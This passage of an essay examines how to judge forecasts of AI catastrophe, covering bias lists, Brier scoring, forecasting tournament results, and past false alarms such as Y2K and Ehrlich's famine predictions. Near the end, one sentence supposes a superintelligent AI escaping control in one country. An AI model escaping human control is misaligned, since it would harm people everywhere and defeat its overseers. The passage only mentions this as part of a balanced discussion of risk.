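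Familiarity with AI products also differs from familiarity with arguments about their dangers. In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned, and 77% of all respondents agreed that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously. At the Harvard event, by contrast, people who had already heard a lot about existential risk began with much the same estimates as newcomers, but the newcomers' estimates rose more. A critic therefore can't predict whether someone will be calm or worried just from knowing they are "familiar with AI".

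The most likely sign of familiarity bias is a remark like "I use it every day and it's fine." Daily use is good evidence about the tasks someone uses the system for, but poor evidence about what a more capable system would do with more freedom. A person who becomes less confident of safety when the conversation turns to more capable systems probably isn't relying on familiarity alone.

### Three lists of biases

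Several writers have listed biases that might distort people's judgment of AI or other catastrophic risks. Most of the biases they list would make people worry too little.

Yudkowsky's chapter has ten main entries, including availability, scope neglect, the bystander effect, hindsight bias, overconfidence, and the anchoring and conjunction effects that distort people's numerical estimates. He applies about six of the ten mainly to the neglect of danger. Hindsight bias, for example, makes people think past disasters were predictable, so they expect too few surprises in future. The other four can raise or lower estimates of danger, and he gives examples of both, but no entry is mainly about excessive fear. Near the end he asks why more people aren't acting on existential risks, and he cites almost every bias in the chapter in his answer.

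In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a shorter list for a research agenda on existential safety. Because many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, he chose five effects that had held up well: the illusion of control, scope neglect, optimism bias, the mere-exposure effect, and escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. A prospective coauthor asked him to cut the list, and he published it years later. Critch said that scope neglect could make people overestimate risks as well as underestimate them, but he applied the other four effects to developers who wrongly think their system is safe. He explained that he concentrated on underestimation because overestimating risk didn't seem to be holding back AI development.

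Roy-Stang and Davies cover 20 of the more than 200 biases that researchers have named. They selected those that seemed relevant to AI safety, then dropped some for which they found weak evidence or no convincing example. Their treatment is more balanced. They note that a run of accidents could make people see a false pattern of danger, that a group of friends could adopt either fear or confidence without thinking, and that optimism and pessimism can exist in the same person. But here too, no entry is mainly about too much worry, and several come only with examples of too little caution. These include normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on as usual, and the ostrich effect, the avoidance of bad news.

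None of the lists includes dread, probability neglect, or negativity bias, the well-documented tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A sceptic could combine these with cascades, conjunction errors in frightening stories, and the human habit of seeing intentions in machines to write an opposite list, of biases that raise estimates of danger. It would look just as scientific, and decent evidence would support many of its items.

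All three lists come from people who wanted to prevent catastrophes, so they say more about underestimating danger than about overestimating it. That doesn't make any of the entries wrong. But the number of entries on each side mostly reflects what the writers were looking for, so it is weak evidence that people underestimate AI risk.

Counting the biases on each side can't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, even if the list is balanced, because biases differ in size. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of some AI disaster, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three biases each cut a person's odds by a fifth, and a fourth triples them. The combined effect is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 3, or about 1.54, which raises her estimate to 7.5% although most of her biases push it down. If the fourth bias multiplied her odds by only 1.5, the combined effect would be about 0.77 and her estimate would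 be 3.9%. Nobody has measured these sizes for beliefs about AI. The biases may also overlap, so that two names describe one effect, and they may be strong in some people and absent in others.

Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning that every true but uncomfortable idea will resemble at least one psychological error. The same is true of every comforting idea. Readers can therefore use a list of biases to decide where to look for errors in a particular argument, but not to judge whether people in general worry too much or too little about AI.

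### Signs and tests

Finding one of these traces is a reason to ask the person a question, and the answer may show that the bias isn't there.

| Bias | Usual direction | Trace in an argument about AI | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Up | The horror or strangeness of the outcome is the main reason for thinking it likely | Does the person also give high probabilities to other dreadful events? |
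| Availability | Either | The case rests on a film, a recent headline or the lack of any precedent | Does the estimate survive a few months, or a different example? |
| Probability neglect | Either | "Any risk is too much", or "it probably won't happen" | Would the person act differently if the risk were a thousand times larger or smaller? |
| Availability cascade | Usually up | Many people hold the view, but they all cite each other | How many reached it independently, and do they say the same in private? |
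| Bystander inaction | Down | "If it were serious, someone would have acted" | Have the people who seem calm studied the danger? |
| Optimism bias | Usually down | "Our models are safer than theirs" | Do outsiders, or rivals' staff, rank the companies the same way? |
| Illusion of control | Usually down | Confidence in a safeguard that nobody has attacked | Has a capable opponent tried to defeat it and failed? |
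| Scope neglect | Either (concern, not probability) | The same reaction to fifty deaths and to eight billion | Do the person's priorities change when only the number of victims changes? |
| Worst past disaster as a limit | Down | "Nothing that bad has ever happened" | Can the person name something that would stop a larger disaster? |
| Comfort through familiarity | Down | "I use it every day", or benefits offered as proof of safety | Does the person's confidence depend on how capable the system is? |

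## Scoring the forecasts that can be scored

We can show that an estimate is wrong by checking it against enough outcomes, but not by pointing to signs of bias. We have no such outcomes for human extinction, but we can now check a great many forecasts about AI, elections and wars.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts, and forecasters of all kinds now use it. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it didn't happen, she scores 0.9² = 0.81. Her Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

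When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.25, and at 100% it is 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". A campaigner who inflates her numbers to get attention can expect a worse score, and so can an executive who understates his.

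A single prize for the winner removes the incentive to report honest probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a contestant in third place near the end of a tournament does better to gamble on bold probabilities than to report his real ones. Commentators on AI face a similar temptation, since audiences remember one spectacular correct call much longer than many sensible forecasts.

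### Calibrated but uninformative

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose Ruth and Omar answer the same 100 questions about whether a particular kind of AI accident will happen within a year, and 20 of the accidents happen. Ruth knows that about a fifth of such accidents occur, so she gives 20% to every question. Omar gives 80% to 20 questions, and 14 of those accidents happen. He gives 10% to the other 80, and 6 of those happen.

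Ruth is perfectly calibrated. Omar is slightly too pessimistic, since his forecasts average 24%. But Omar's Brier score is 0.10 and Ruth's is 0.16, because he can tell which accidents are likely and she can't.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate these two abilities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Forecasts are first grouped by the probability given. **Reliability** is the squared difference between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Despite the name, a low number is good. **Resolution** is the squared difference between each group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. **Uncertainty** is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.2 × 0.8,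 and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.10 |

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split as follows. If a forecaster gives probability p to a group of events and a share q of them happen, her average squared error in that group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the group's contribution to reliability, and the second, averaged over all the groups, equals uncertainty minus resolution.

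*Calibration in Context* (2026) uses a forecast like Ruth's as a reference point because it is calibrated but doesn't discriminate between events at all. Someone who gives every frightening story about AI a 5% chance might be as well calibrated, but wouldn't help a regulator decide which stories to act on.

Brier scores also depend on the questions. Uncertainty is 0.25 if half of the events happen but only 0.09 if one in ten does, so even a lazy forecaster scores well on rare events. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments. Luck also affects scores. If each event has an even chance of happening, a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance over 100 questions of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his own department's World Cup tournament in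 2010 by a margin of 0.002 and thinks he probably got lucky. Few commentators have made even 100 scorable forecasts about AI, so two or three good calls are weak evidence of skill.

### Experts who expected too much trouble

The clearest recent measurement of pessimism comes from forecasts about American democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks several hundred experts how likely various events are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people. On average, 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% of them happened.

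The experts' errors were small for events they thought unlikely and large for those they thought more likely. Their forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and 3% of those events happened. Events given a 40–50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and those given over 90% happened 61% of the time.

Little compares the experts with someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. Individual experts did better, at 0.20, so they look somewhat informed. But someone who had given every event a 22% chance, the share that actually happened, would have beaten them with a score of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). That standard is partly unfair because nobody knew the 22% in advance, but it shows that the experts' excess pessimism more than cancelled out what they knew about individual events.

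Correcting for the pessimism made the forecasts more accurate. Little estimated how often events had happened at each level of forecast, then replaced the experts' probabilities with those frequencies. This lowered the individual score from 0.20 to 0.14. Correcting the median of all the experts' forecasts gave a score of 0.10. The correction may work less well on new events, since Little fitted it to the same ones he used to calculate these scores. It leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged, because 13 of the 16 events to which the median expert gave more than 75% happened. But it lowered the forecast that the Senate would remove its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

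This comes much closer to proving bias than most accusations in the AI debate do. The standard is what happened, and the forecasts departed from it by 23 percentage points. There is also some evidence that general gloom was the mechanism, because the experts who rated American democracy lowest overestimated bad events the most. But Bright Line Watch asked about too few neutral or good events to test whether the experts overestimated those as well. If they did, their error would be overestimating the chance of events in general, not pessimism. Many of the events also depended on the same president and the same elections, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent events would.

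Bright Line Watch still applies the correction. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives a corrected expert probability of 14% that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a similar probability, 17%. But the group did not correct a new type of forecast, about what would follow if an event happened. It suspected that these were also too pessimistic, but it had no past results to calculate a correction from.

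The same caution applies to AI. Cutting Hubinger's "more than 10%" in half because political scientists overestimate trouble would mean applying a correction drawn from different people answering different questions. Calm forecasters can also be surprised. Bright Line Watch reports that Metaculus forecasters gave 13% and 7% to two events that happened. Forecasters are still well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they give roughly 10% happen.

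### The 2022 tournament's first results

For AI, the best record so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts gave the estimates of extinction risk described earlier. They also answered shorter-term questions. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those 38.

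Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute looked at the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
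| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, giving the actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The questions aren't independent, because a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could account for all four results. Multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but the evidence is probably worth much less than that, and perhaps little more than the ratio from a single question.

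On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters and experts had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million respectively. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer only on AI. They may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. It may also be that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology, and AI happened to advance quickly.

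Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

But individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

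Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a separate exercise for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But these forecasters were looking only one year ahead and had already seen several years of rapid progress.

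### What the missing correlation rules out

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The coefficients were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither sceptics nor worried researchers can therefore claim that the tournament's best forecasters tended to agree with them about the risk. With over 150 participants, a strong relationship between measured accuracy and concern would probably have shown up.

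A weaker relationship could still exist. Thirty-eight questions are too few to separate skill from luck, and luck would partly hide any real connection between skill and concern. The scores also combine AI with hydrogen, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well but knew nothing about electrolysis might have earned an average score. To find out whether people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about it, the institute would have to correlate views on AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone, and four benchmarks driven by the same surprise would make a poor test. Some estimates of extinction risk may still be better than others, but we can't identify them from a correlation near zero in this record.

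Even perfect short-run forecasters might disagree about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain year, but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

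The institute tried to find such proxies in its study of 22 sceptics and worried forecasters. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that, of the questions they found that would be settled by 2030, the best could be expected to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point.

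### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Very few people have recorded probabilities for events decades away and then waited to see what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts on a small scale in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Some participants specialized in one of these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists.

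On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. Both groups were well calibrated. The specialists' advantage came mostly from resolution, which was twice as high as the generalists', so they were better at picking out which countries would go nuclear. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, with scores of 0.097 and 0.092.

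Both specialists and generalists overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50% chance, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and generalists 45%. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate dangers that made their own field look important, as critics say AI safety researchers do. On borders, the average forecasts were too low, though the error was clear only for the five-year forecasts. So forecasters can be too worried about one danger and too relaxed about another, and calling someone "a pessimist" may not predict which way their next forecast will be wrong.

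The study shows that people can sometimes forecast decades ahead, but it offers limited help with AI. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, the samples were tiny, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have well-known causes. Superintelligence would be new, and many people expect it to change the world quickly.

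The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists scored better. The specialists may have had good reasons for their lower forecasts, but anyone who made the same forecasts for bad reasons would have scored just as well.

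The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the second forecast was a hundred times lower. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, without the minus sign, so these two forecasters would score 4.6 and 9.2.

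### Why quiet years settle little

Suppose one person gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100, and another gives it 0.12%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the less worried person will naturally feel vindicated. How strongly this supports their forecast depends on how likely each person thought it was that those ten years would pass without one.

The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is f, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% yearly risk comes to about 63% over a century. Solving for f over the 74 years from the end of 2026 gives the yearly risks in the table below, which includes a much more worried forecaster for comparison.

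| Credence in catastrophe by 2100 | Yearly risk | Chance of a quiet decade | Chance of no catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.0016% | 99.98% | 99.88% |
| 20% | 0.30% | 97% | 80% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 67% | 5% |

A quiet decade would favor the calmest forecaster over the one at 20% by a likelihood ratio of 99.98 ÷ 97, or about 1.03. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would move from 50% to just under 51% in favor of the calmest. If nothing went wrong until 2100, the ratio would still be only 1.25, and she would reach about 56%.

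A decade without catastrophe counts for more against the person at 95%, with a ratio of 1.5, and reaching 2100 safely would count for a lot, with a ratio of 20. People who say catastrophe is nearly certain risk their reputations much more than people who say the chance is one in five.

The assumption of constant risk matters too. If the person at 20% expects no danger before 2040, because she thinks sufficiently powerful AI will take that long to build, she and the calm forecaster both expect a quiet decade, so a quiet decade is no evidence of which is right. If she instead puts 15 of her 20 percentage points in the next ten years, she gives a quiet decade only an 85% chance, and the ratio rises to about 1.18. To learn from quiet years, we therefore need to know when worried forecasters expect the danger to come.

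Another problem is that survivors can never score an extinction forecast as a hit. Imagine 100 copies of Earth on which the 20% estimate is exactly right, so AI kills everyone on 20 of them by 2100. On the other 80, the 0.12% forecast gets a Brier score of almost zero and the 20% forecast gets 0.04, so the 0.12% forecast looks more accurate to every survivor who checks. If someone could score all 100 copies, the 20% forecast would do better, with an average of 0.16 against 0.20.

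Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so we should expect to find that every past one was wrong, whether or not it was reasonable. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to score the forecasts of it, which is one reason to ask about smaller disasters as well.

### Dates that have passed

A prediction that gives a date but no probability can still fail, and people on every side of the AI debate have made such predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, then about 20, argued that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default wipe out humanity. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the board game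 Go, but it took 19.

These failures are a reason to be wary of confident dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. But a missed date is better evidence about a person's timing than about the danger. Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology in 2010, which should make readers trust his dates less, but that doesn't settle what superintelligence would do if someone built it.

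A failed forecast also counts more against someone who was more confident, so if an event didn't happen by 2010, that counts much more against someone who gave it a 90% chance than against someone who gave it 20%. Hut said only that it "may" take a century, which is compatible with almost any probability. The superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance left a much clearer record, and it would be unfair to judge them more harshly than Hut because of that clarity.

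Predictions of doom and of stagnation also fail at different times. A prediction that AI won't do something for a hundred years can be proved wrong at any moment, but can't be proved right until the century is over. A prediction of extinction by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030 arrives. If we list long-range predictions today, the list will therefore include sceptics who have already been proved wrong but none who have been proved right, even if most of them eventually turn out to be right.

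In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since Yudkowsky couldn't use the money if the world had ended. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by that date.

Scoring the steps that would come before a catastrophe is usually more informative. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing. If he doesn't, it will be 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09, in favor of the superforecasters' view.

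## What past false alarms and ignored warnings can show

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, so people in the AI debate often judge it by how earlier warnings about other things turned out. Sceptics cite false alarms, and worried researchers cite warnings that people ignored. Both choose a **reference class**, a group of cases to compare AI with, and use it to estimate a **base rate**, which is how often something happens in that group.

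### The argument from past panics

In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that 100 to 200 million people would starve to death each year for the next ten years, or one to two billion in all. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, and the world's population has since more than doubled. Three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared his warning to Ehrlich's. The editorial said its writers would be concerned about AI if they hadn't already heard "countless predictions" of this kind.

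In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the fear of AI as one more in a long line of panics, and says they were all mistaken. One is the fear that machines will put everyone out of work, which he traces back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery from 1811. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was about to cause mass unemployment, but two years later the unemployment rate was below 4%. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, also recalls 1940s newspapers that called computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control.

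Mueller (2026) also discusses forecasts of war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war and that he didn't believe anyone could prevent it.

A list like this is more persuasive if the forecasts failed for a shared reason that also applies to AI. Recht (2026) suggests one in *The Doom Franchise*. Ehrlich's forecasts and the computer models in the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* projected exponential growth forward to disaster, and Recht thinks people who forecast doom from AI do the same with machine intelligence. Such projections often fail because people respond to the trend. When food is scarce, for example, its price rises and farmers have more reason to grow it.

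This version of the argument can be tested by asking whether what rescued people last time would work again. Workers who lost their jobs to machines could usually move, sometimes after years of hardship, to work that machines couldn't do. That is a good reason to expect displaced workers to find other work if AI can do some jobs, but not if it can do all of them. Recht also points out that companies are spending trillions of dollars to make the predicted AI capabilities real, whereas no one made a comparable effort to cause a famine. He therefore calls the AI forecasts "design documents". If he is right, forecasts of rapid AI progress are more likely to come true than Ehrlich's were, although that doesn't show that the result would be deadly.

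The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, treats the pattern as a law. It describes a "tech panic cycle" that ends when the public moves on and "the tech apocalypse never arrives". One of its examples is a 2000 article in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which the magazine followed with a calmer one in 2008. But Joy was writing about what machines might do from around 2030 onwards, so a change of tone in 2008 couldn't refute him. The cycle also gives no way to tell, during a panic, whether it will prove justified.

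### The argument from ignored warnings

In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999, and asbestos diseases still kill thousands of people there every year. Asbestos is one of the best-known cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* says the volume's 14 case studies include "loud and late" warnings that people ignored even after the evidence had become clear.

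Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy collected more cases in their 2017 book *Warnings*. The investigator Harry Markopolos began telling American regulators in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, but the fraud lasted until 2008. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told Japanese officials that a huge tsunami had struck the coast near the Fukushima nuclear plant in the year 869. Another flooded the plant in 2011. The second half of the book is about people whose warnings might come true next, including Yudkowsky.

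Governments did act on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 countries agreed to limit CFCs. CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cites a United Nations estimate that this action will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

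Cases like these show that experts who predict disaster are sometimes right, but not how often. Clarke and Eddy started with disasters and looked for people who had predicted them. To learn how reliable such warnings are, they would also have needed to include the investigators who accused honest fund managers and the geologists who feared waves that never came. Few people remember those false alarms. Ehrlich's critics leave out warnings that led to successful treaties, because people soon see the result as ordinary regulation and forget the warning.

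### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's editors knew that their first volume was one-sided. They had asked industry representatives for cases in which regulators took precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, published in 2013. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few authors.

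Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger didn't exist. Only four of the 88 cases they reviewed met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
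| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu in 1976, a corn disease in 1971 |

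Hansen and Tickner found that regulators had overreacted in four of the 88 alleged false alarms they collected. That is less than 5%, but it isn't the false alarm rate for warnings in general, because they collected accusations of false alarm, not warnings. They also asked whether regulators had overreacted, whereas someone thinking about AI wants to know whether the people who raised the alarm were right. For example, the people who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism were wrong, but the case isn't one of the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

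The unsettled cases matter even more. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56%. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a response to an earlier version of the review, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that even some of the "real" risks were unproven. He said the reviewers had, for instance, treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

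They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, where people fail to act on a real danger. Their method can't support this because they never counted misses in a comparable way. But they show that people who compile lists of false alarms are careless about what they include. Even if Cox is right about many of the 28, critics had listed damage to the ozone layer, a real danger, as a false alarm.

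An alarm can also be reasonable and still turn out to be false. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died after catching a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the program after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. No pandemic followed. Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight, given what scientists knew at the time. If each new strain has a one in ten chance of causing a pandemic, perfectly calibrated experts who warn about every one will raise about nine false alarms for each true one.

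Critics who count failed warnings need to record how confident each forecaster was. Morgenthau was nearly certain that nuclear war would happen, so the failure of his forecast counts heavily against him. Mueller complains that today's AI alarmists are "more cagey", because a person who gives extinction a 10% chance can claim in ten years to have been 90% right. Critics could still refute a long series of such forecasts. If experts gave a 10% chance to each of fifty independent disasters, and their forecasts were well calibrated, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that none of the disasters happened.

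### Y2K and warnings that people act on

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion looking for this bug, known as Y2K, and on January 1, 2000, almost everything kept working. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the bug may never have been a serious threat.

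In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005), an economist, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, a view he had stated publicly in 1999. His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travelers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious failures, nor did the many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations.

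Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. Many organizations' financial systems had to start handling dates in 2000 during 1999. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also no critical failures. He attributes the spending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who skipped the repairs risked a lawsuit if anything broke, but one who paid for unnecessary repairs could always say they had worked.

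Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy wasn't really unprepared. *Y2K aftermath* (The CFO, 2000) reports that large companies in Italy and Spain worked on the problem, with help from countries that had started earlier and paid more. An article in The Conversation points out that software companies sent their fixes worldwide, protecting even customers who had done nothing. A research company put the cost of Y2K hype at $70 billion, but New Zealand's Y2K commissioner objected that the company had drawn its conclusions from countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology (Barton, *New Zealand Herald*).

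Computer failures are also direct evidence that the Y2K bug was real. One American state left three computers unrepaired, and they shut down when the date changed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received the wrong risk figure for Down's syndrome.

Quiggin doubts that less dependence on technology explains much. Computers were everywhere in Italy too, he says, and if old code was the problem, countries with older computers should have suffered more. He also argues that if Italy could wait and borrow other people's fixes, Australia could have done the same. That argument works for Australia but not for every country, because somebody had to write the fixes. Shared software also can't explain why lifts and factory machines kept running in places where nobody had checked them one by one, which the most alarming accounts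 said was necessary.

The two sides of the Y2K debate disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin supports a vigorous effort to fix the systems that organizations can't do without, with the rest repaired if it broke. The evidence fits that view fairly well. The warning about large, old business systems was probably sound, but the warning about almost everything containing a chip was mostly a false alarm, so Y2K should be counted partly as each.

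Anyone can rescue a failed forecast by saying that the warning worked, so that claim needs evidence too. There is evidence for it in the case of the ozone layer, where scientists measured the damage before most of the cuts in CFCs took place. Ehrlich's warning can't have been what prevented the famine he forecast, because higher-yielding wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. Other forecasts were conditional from the start. The Issues & Insights editorial quotes President Carter's 1977 statement that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, but omits his condition that consumption kept growing by 5% a year. Consumption hardly grew over the following ten years.

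A superintelligent AI that escaped control in one country would threaten all the others, so researchers might not be able to compare countries that took precautions with countries that didn't. They can make such comparisons for smaller AI accidents, for example between companies that restrict what their AI agents can do and companies that let them run freely.

### What a failed prediction proves

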